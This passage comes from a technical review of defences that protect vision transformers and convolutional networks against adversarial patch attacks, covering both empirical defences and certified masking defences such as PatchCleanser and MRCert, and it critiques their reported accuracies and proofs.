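*Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* treats self-attention as estimating a probability density from the tokens, then either reduces the weight of outliers or uses the median of means. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on images under adversarial attack, with similar accuracy on clean data. Those results don't show how well the defence resists a patch designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the rule could keep the patch's values just inside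 the range that the method accepts.

### Training a model to spread its attention

Smoothing changes a finished model, but training can also discourage concentrated attention. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, found that ViTs tend to rely on a few important tokens, which they call token overfocusing. Those tokens weren't robust to noise and blur, so these corruptions often changed the attention patterns drastically. This supports spreading attention more widely, but results on natural corruption poorly predict robustness to adversarial patches.

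Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about adversarial attacks on anomaly detectors, which look for defects in products or signs of disease in medical scans. (Their paper is also called *PatchGuard* but is unrelated to the defence that uses BagNets.) They divided brain scans into five groups by attention degree, the average number of tokens that each token attends to. Attacks did less damage to the groups with a higher degree.

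Their mathematical argument starts from the change that an attacker wants in the output of an attention layer. To find the input change that produces it, the attacker has to undo the mixing by the attention table S. Nafez and colleagues derive the bound

‖δ‖ ≤ λ ‖U‖

where δ is the input change, U depends on the desired output change, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the pseudo-inverse of S. If every token attends only to itself, λ is 1, and otherwise it is usually larger. They conclude that spread-out attention forces the attacker to make a larger change. But the inequality gives only an upper limit on δ. A higher limit doesn't mean that the attacker actually needs a larger change.

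The argument also fits patch attacks poorly. It predicts that local attention is easier to attack, and Nafez and colleagues compare such attention to a convolutional network with small receptive fields. But Swin and the ResNets generally did better than DeiT against patches. The prediction fits whole-image attacks better, where Swin-T did worse than DeiT-S. A patch can also still concentrate attention that is widely spread on the clean image.

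In practice, Nafez and colleagues add a penalty during adversarial training. For a layer with n input tokens, it is

R = 1 / (sum of all attention weights that are no larger than 1/n)

Lowering R raises the small weights, and because each row sums to 1, the large weights must fall. The penalty applies only to the last layer. On photographs of industrial products, it raised the detection score under attack from 60.7 to 71.1 and lowered the clean score from 89.3 to 88.1. The score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random defective image above a random normal one. Across four datasets, the clean score fell by 0.9 to 3.3 points.

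The attacks took 1,000 gradient steps on the defended model, so they tested it against an attacker with full access. But they changed each pixel by at most 8/255, and none used an adversarial patch.

### STRAP-ViT: transforming unusual tokens

*STRAP-ViT* leaves the attention formula alone and alters tokens before they reach the first attention layer. It needs no training and works in four steps:

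- The model cuts the image into tokens and adds the position vectors as usual.
- For each token, a softmax turns the entries of its vector into a probability distribution p. The defence compares p with q, the average distribution at that position in clean images.
- It selects the tokens that differ most from the clean average.
- It transforms each selected token at random, and the rest of the model runs normally.

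The comparison uses the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The divergence is 0 if p and q are the same and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), for instance, it is about 0.10, and its square root is 0.32.

The defence uses three transformations. The first shortens a token's vector if it exceeds a set length, the second shrinks and shifts the vector, and the third replaces the vector with its softmax. For each token, the defence picks one, two or all three and applies them in random order, which gives 15 possible sequences. The randomness makes it harder for an attacker to prepare a patch for a particular sequence.

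The main tests use ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, with patches from Brown and colleagues' method, LaVAN and GDPA, an attack that generates patches with a neural network. These are the accuracies:

| Attack | 40-pixel patch, no defence | 40-pixel patch, STRAP-ViT | 50-pixel patch, no defence | 50-pixel patch, STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' method | 3.6% | 78.8% | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LaVAN | 7.4% | 79.2% | 0.3% | 78.5% |
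| GDPA | 31.9% | 77.2% | 12.9% | 76.1% |

The defence lowered clean accuracy from 80.5% to 80.1%. On Caltech-101, a smaller collection of object photographs, clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The paper also reports good results with DINOv2 and against RP2, an attack that used two to five patches per image.

Several figures look wrong. Three of the four rows for RP2 match the GDPA results in all eight accuracy figures, although the attack and the number of patches differ. One top-5 accuracy for DINOv2 is 100.3%. The defence also supposedly raised DINOv2's clean accuracy from 83.8% to 86.0%, which is surprising for a method that removes information.

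The number of transformed tokens doesn't fit the description either. The paper aims to cover at least half of the patch with two to eight tokens, but two tokens contain 512 pixels, at most 32% of a 40-pixel-wide square patch. Such a patch always touches at least nine tokens, so transforming two would leave at least seven unaltered. An attacker could make two tokens unusual enough for the defence to select them and put the effective part of the patch in the others.

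*STRAP-ViT* describes an adaptive attack that lowered accuracy by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. If that means percentage points, accuracy on ImageNet could fall to about 65%, well below the results in the table. The attack was designed to keep the patch's divergence below the highest value in the clean image and also to make the patch survive the transformations. An attacker needs only one of these, because the defence doesn't transform a patch it fails to detect, and detection doesn't matter if the patch survives the transformations. Imposing both conditions may have made the attack weaker than necessary.

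### Filtered-ViT: cleaning the image before classification

A defence that looks for one damaged region can fail when there are several. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) instead filters the whole image, so it doesn't need a count of the patches.

Their filter replaces each pixel's colour with a kind of median of the colours around it. For pixel i, it finds the colour z that minimises

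Σ_j w(i, j) ‖z − x_j‖

where x_j is the colour of neighbouring pixel j. The weight w(i, j) is larger if the two pixels have similar colours, if they are close together, or if pixel j scores highly on an attention map. The filter does this in windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. It then averages the three results, giving more weight to those that fit their surroundings well.

A Smoothed-ViT then classifies many copies of the filtered image, each showing only a small part of it, and takes a vote. Khanal and colleagues tested the system on ImageNet with LaVAN patches in the corners. The ResNet50 in the table uses the same voting method, without the filter:

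| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | ResNet50 with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, covering 1% of the image | 53.2% | 43.8% | 30.2% |
| One, covering 2% | 46.7% | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| One, covering 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 20.1% |
| Four, covering 1% each | 46.3% | 31.2% | 18.3% |

The filter adds 15.1 points against four small patches, but only 1.4 against one patch with the same total area. The size of the filter's windows could explain the difference. When a window lies entirely inside a patch, the filter can blur the attacker's pattern but has no clean colours to replace it with. A patch that covers 1% of a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels wide, so even the largest window lies entirely inside the patch for more than half of its pixels. For a 4% patch, this is true of at least three quarters of the pixels.

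The attention map could also help the attacker, because the formula gives more weight to pixels that receive more attention, including those in a patch that hijacks attention. The map still helped in Khanal and colleagues' tests, where removing it lowered robust accuracy from 51.7% to 48.3%. Using a single window size lowered it more, to 45.6%.

Khanal and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat the median filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could use blocks of colour wider than 7 pixels, which it largely preserves, or include the filter when computing gradients.

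It is also unclear how much the defence lowers clean accuracy. The paper lists clean accuracies from 85.1% down to 67.5%, depending on the number and size of the patches, even though clean images contain no patches. It gives no figure for the same transformer without the defence.

In the table, the transformer was 12 to 15 points more accurate than ResNet50 when both used the same voting method. Without a defence, the order is usually reversed. ResNet50 also had lower clean accuracy, so the gap doesn't show that the transformer loses a smaller share of its correct answers.

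### Adversarial training against Patch-Fool

Fu and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 on whole-image changes of up to 4/255. These are the models' accuracies under Patch-Fool before and after that training:

| Tokens attacked | DeiT-Ti, before | DeiT-Ti, after | ResNet-18, before | ResNet-18, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.02% | 66.35% | 71.78% | 60.13% |
| 1 | 4.01% | 22.48% | 12.66% | 23.48% |
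| 2 | 0.12% | 6.25% | 2.60% | 11.58% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 0.72% | 0.12% | 2.69% |

When the attack changes one token, the gap shrinks from almost 9 points to 1. A 1-point gap is within the margin of error if this test used the same 2,500 images as the main benchmark. With two tokens changed, ResNet-18 is still more than 5 points ahead. With four, both models fail on nearly every image.

The near-tie arises partly because the training lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by almost 12 points and DeiT-Ti's by fewer than 6. Attacks still removed a larger share of the transformer's correct answers. With one token attacked, ResNet-18 kept 39% of its clean accuracy and DeiT-Ti kept 34%. With two, they kept 19% and 9%.

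The Patch-Fool tests assumed an attacker with full access to the retrained models. But the training included whole-image attacks and no adversarial patches, and it helped much more against whole-image attacks. Under one with a limit of 2/255, DeiT-Ti's accuracy rose from 0.08% to 41.83%. Raising the training limit from 2/255 to 4/255 increased DeiT-Ti's accuracy with one token attacked only from 19.75% to 22.48%, and lowered its accuracy on clean images by about 1 point.

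The ranking of the architectures may not hold for larger models, since Croce and Hein found that an adversarially trained DeiT-S did better than a comparable ResNet-50 under their patch attack. Their models were also trained only on whole-image changes, so neither result shows how the architectures would compare after training on patches.

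## Dropping and masking tokens to certify predictions

Unlike the defences described so far, a certified defence can prove for some images that no patch up to a stated size, whatever its content or position, will change the prediction. PatchGuard can prove this for BagNets because their small receptive fields limit how many features a patch can affect. Global attention has no such limit. Certified defences for transformers therefore run the model on many copies of the image, each with a different part hidden, so that some copies contain none of the patch.

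The proofs assume that the attacker fully controls the model's answer on every copy of the image where any part of the patch is visible, so it doesn't matter how easily a patch can hijack attention. The number of images a defence can certify depends on how often the model is right when part of the image is missing, and transformers are good at classifying incomplete images.

### Why transformers suit these defences

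Salman and colleagues trained transformers and ResNets on ImageNet images that were blacked out except for a 19-pixel-wide vertical band. ViT-S was up to 12 points more accurate on these images than ResNet-50. They argue that attention can concentrate on the visible part from the first layer, while a convolutional network has to build up its receptive field gradually and also process the black area. The result is also consistent with DeiT's lead over ResNet when noise or blur damages part of the image.

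A transformer can also skip the hidden parts, because attention works for any number of tokens. The model can add the position vectors first, then delete the tokens that are completely hidden and process the rest, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. Salman and colleagues found that deleting hidden tokens hardly changed accuracy.

A convolution needs a value at every point under its filter, so a hidden region must be filled, usually with zeros, and takes as long to process as a visible region of the same size. A convolutional network could process a cropped rectangle, but it has no simple way to skip scattered squares while keeping the rest of the image in place.

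### A vote among vertical bands

Salman and colleagues' defence, smoothed vision transformers, uses a voting method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi had developed with convolutional networks. For an image 224 pixels wide, the defence makes 224 copies. Each shows only one vertical band b pixels wide, starting at a different column and wrapping around the edge if necessary. The model classifies each copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

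A patch m pixels wide overlaps a band only if the band starts at one of m + b − 1 consecutive columns. The patch can therefore affect at most

Δ = m + b − 1

votes. In the worst case, all of these votes went to the winning class on the clean image, and the patch moves them all to the runner-up. The winner loses Δ votes and the runner-up gains Δ, so the prediction is safe if

votes for the winner > votes for the runner-up + 2Δ

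For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel bands, Δ is 50, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 100 votes for the prediction to be certified. A result of 170 to 30 is certified, because the worst patch could only change it to 120 to 80. But a patch could change a result of 150 to 60 to 100 to 110, so that result isn't certified.

Wider bands show the model more of the image but let the patch affect more votes. With 37-pixel bands, the required lead rises to more than 136 votes. On ImageNet, the two effects roughly cancelled out in ViT-B's certified accuracy (the share of test images with a correct and certified prediction), which was 38.3% with 19-pixel bands and 38.2% with 37-pixel bands. The wider bands raised its accuracy on clean images from 69.3% to 73.2%.

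Deleting tokens means the 224 runs need much less computation. A 19-pixel band touches two of the 14 token columns for most offsets and never more than three, so the model processes at most 42 of the 196 image tokens. The number of token pairs in each attention layer falls to less than 5% of the original.

Using only every tenth band saves more time. ViT-B then took 3.2 seconds for 1,024 images instead of 31.5, and its certified accuracy fell only to 36.9%. For bands s pixels apart, the paper's appendix gives the number of affected votes as ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉, which omits the band width b. The published accuracies instead fit ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉, which is 5 votes here.

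### Transformers and ResNets under the same vote

Salman and colleagues compared three pairs of models with 19-pixel bands. Certified accuracy is for a 32-pixel patch, about 2% of the image, and the times are for 1,024 images:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with the vote | Certified accuracy | Time with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 5 million | 72.0% | 52.3% | 22.9% | 6.8 s |
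| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 69.8% | 50.6% | 19.8% | 39.8 s |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 79.7% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 81.7% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s |

In every pair, the transformer is smaller than the convolutional network but has higher certified accuracy. ViT-S leads ResNet-50 by 13 points, although ResNet-50 is more robust under most one-token attacks on undefended models.

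About half of that lead comes from the band width. ResNet-50 needs wider bands in training, and its certified accuracy rose to 27% when Salman and colleagues trained and tested it with 37-pixel bands. ViT-S gained only about 1 point from a better width, so it still leads by about 6 points.

Training may explain part of the remaining gap. The transformers started from DeiT weights and the ResNets from standard published weights. DeiT's training included CutMix, which greatly improved ResNet-50's results in Bai and colleagues' patch test. All the models then trained on bands for 30 epochs, but this may not have removed the difference. A ResNet-50 trained with the DeiT recipe would make the comparison fairer.

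The difference in speed is larger. The vote made ResNet-50 about 220 times slower, almost exactly the number of copies, but ViT-S only about 35 times slower. The ResNets' times were the same for every band width, which suggests that they always processed the full image, including the black areas. They would probably run faster on the cropped bands alone, but Salman and colleagues didn't time this.

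### PatchCensor: proving that an attack raises an alarm

The vote is a form of certified recovery, which guarantees that the defence returns the right label despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only that the defence either returns the right label or raises an alarm, so a patch can't cause an unnoticed error.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) presents a detection method for transformers that hides tokens inside the attention layers by stopping all other tokens from attending to them. This is equivalent to setting a hidden token's logit to minus infinity in the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero, so the output is the same as if the token had been deleted.

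PatchCensor runs the model many times, hiding a different block of tokens each time. Wherever the patch is, at least one run hides every token the patch touches. For example, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 3 by 3 tokens, and hiding every possible 3 by 3 block would take 144 runs. Blocks of 5 by 5 tokens, each shifted three tokens from the next, cover the same patch positions in 16 runs but hide more of the image each time.

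If all the runs agree with the ordinary prediction, there is no alarm. Suppose they all give the correct label on a clean image, and an attacker then adds a patch. The run that excludes the patch receives the same information as before, so it still gives the correct label. If the patch changes the ordinary prediction, that run disagrees with it and the alarm goes off.

Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 67.1% on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image. The method needs no retraining, and its clean accuracy is 81.8%, the same as the undefended model's. But the gap between certified and clean accuracy means that about 15% of clean images get the right label and also trigger a false alarm.

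An attacker can also set off the alarm deliberately. That may be acceptable if a person can take over, but a driverless car still has to act.

### PatchCleanser: recovering the right label with two masks

*PatchCleanser* recovers the label without raising an alarm, and it works with any image classifier because it hides pixels rather than tokens. It starts with a set of square masks, at least one of which covers all of the patch wherever it is. If the masks are s pixels apart, each must be at least m + s − 1 pixels wide to guarantee this for a patch m pixels wide. The standard setting for a 32-pixel patch is a 6 by 6 grid of masks, each 64 pixels wide and mostly 33 pixels apart.

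The defence classifies the image once with each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that label. Otherwise it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask:

- If the answer stays the same with all the second masks, the defence returns it.
- If any second mask changes the answer, the defence rejects it and tries the next one.
- If it rejects all the minority answers, it returns the majority label.

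A prediction is certified if the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. With 36 masks there are 666 such pairs. The proof takes the three ways in which the defence can return a label:

- If the first round is unanimous, the label is correct, because one of the masks covers the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the answer back to the correct label.
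- If the correct label is in the minority, it does survive, because the first mask that covers the patch leaves a clean image, which the model classifies correctly under any second mask. The defence therefore falls back on the majority only when the majority is right.

The paper tested this procedure on three types of network. These are the ImageNet results for a patch covering 2% of the image:

| Model | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy | Certified accuracy as a share of undefended accuracy |
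|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% | 64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 73% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% | 67% |

The transformer again beats the ResNet, by 9 points. But ViT-B is much larger than a ResNet-50, and its certified accuracy under the band vote was almost 7 points higher than ViT-S's, so size could account for much of the gap. ResMLP, which has no attention, did about as well as the ResNet despite lower clean accuracy, so tolerance of missing regions doesn't require attention.

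PatchCleanser loses far less clean accuracy than the band vote because each masked copy still shows most of the image. One 64-pixel mask hides about 8% of the image, whereas a copy that keeps only a 19-pixel band hides about 92%. PatchCleanser doesn't delete tokens, so its transformer has no special speed advantage. The ViT version took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. A setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

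It is easier to certify that an attack will trigger an alarm than to certify that the model will predict the correct label. *PatchCleanser* tested Minority Reports, an older detection method, with the same ViT and masks as its own method, and certified accuracy reached 74.3%, but with lower clean accuracy. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, Minority Reports and PatchCleanser each certified roughly 60% of images.

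### How much training can change

A study of traffic signs shows that architecture alone doesn't determine how well a network copes with masks. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on German road signs. The network classified 99.2% of clean signs correctly without the defence, but its certified accuracy with PatchCleanser was only 4.8% for patches covering 2.4% of the image.

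The masks were wide enough to hide the symbol in the middle of a sign. With the digits covered, signs for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues then retrained the network on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

The 55-point gain is far larger than any gap between transformers and ResNets in the ImageNet comparisons. The study included no transformer, used 2,000 test images and trained each version only once. Even so, it shows why comparisons of certified accuracy need matched training as much as comparisons of attacks do.

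### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent certified accuracies. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, it reports 75.5% for ViT-B/16 and 69.8% for a ResNet, both more than 13 points above PatchCleanser. CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch.

However, the paper's theorems prove only that the masks cover the patch, not that the defence then chooses the right label. If the predictions for the masked images disagree, CertMask returns a label that occurs exactly six times or, if there is none, the majority label. By the paper's formula, its settings for a 2% patch require 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give the right label, one other mask also gives it, and the remaining 1,169 all give the same wrong label. The right label then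 has seven votes instead of six, so the defence returns the majority label, which is wrong.

An attacker might find it hard to produce that pattern, but a certificate has to rule it out. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% for Minority Reports and may reflect the same weaker guarantee that a patch can't go undetected. The claimed saving in computation is also doubtful at these settings, since PatchCleanser with 36 masks never needs more than 666 runs.

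Lyu and colleagues list 64.9% as the best earlier result for a transformer, from Greedy Cutout, a 2023 method that trains PatchCleanser's classifier on partly hidden images. This appears to be the highest figure for recovery with a complete proof, even after the work of 2025 and 2026.

Recent research has instead extended what a certificate can cover. PatchCleanser certifies clean, labelled images, so the results estimate how often the defence will work but can't guarantee the prediction for a particular image from a camera. If that image already contains a patch, the copy in which a mask hides the patch gets the right label while the unmasked image gets a wrong one, so the check for agreement fails.

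*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this with up to four masks. If the image appears to contain a patch, the defence looks for a first mask after which adding any three more masks leaves the predicted label unchanged. If it finds one, it can prove that the label is the one it would have given the clean image, assuming the image contains at most one patch of the stated size.

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with *PatchCURE* (2023), a successor to PatchCleanser that aims for a better balance between robustness and computation, and with VOT, a voting method. All three used the same transformer. These are the ImageNet results for 32-pixel patches:

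| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy on clean images | Still certified after any one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Not possible |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The stronger guarantee lowers certified accuracy on clean images by 14 points compared with PatchCURE. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images with real 32-pixel patches, which reduced the undefended transformer's accuracy to 0%. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 24.8% of these images. PatchCURE returned the right label for 62.2%, but couldn't certify any of them.

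Chan (2025) also extends certified detection in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. The method, HiCert, can certify some images even when the model misclassifies them or its predictions change under different masks. Earlier detection methods handled such images poorly. Chan reports that HiCert certifies significantly more images and misses fewer harmful ones.

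Other work applies masks to new tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies models that list several objects in an image by treating each possible object as a separate yes-or-no question. *CertVLA* (2026) adapts the two-mask check to robots and returns an action only if it remains consistent under every second mask.

### What the certificates leave out

The guarantees depend on the assumed size of the patch. A mask designed for a 32-pixel patch can't always cover a 33-pixel one. The relevant size is the patch's size in the image, so a sticker that covers 2% of a photograph covers about 8% when the camera is half as far away. Assuming a larger patch is safer but requires larger masks. With ViT, *PatchCleanser*'s certified accuracy fell from 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch to 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch.

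Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, it fell from 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the image to 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of the same area. Two squares of 1% each reduced it to 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one square of 2%. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any 224-pixel image against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

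Certification also still requires a lot of computation. MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Running the masked copies in parallel on several cards would take less time but the same total computation.

The best masking defences now lose only about 1 point of clean accuracy, compared with 12 for ViT-B under the original band vote. But even the best recovery result leaves more than a third of ImageNet images without a certificate against a 2% patch. An uncertified prediction isn't necessarily easy to attack. On the traffic signs, the defended, retrained ResNet-50 classified 85.7% of patched images correctly, although its certified accuracy was 60.0%. However, those patches targeted the undefended network, and an attack on the whole system could do more damage.
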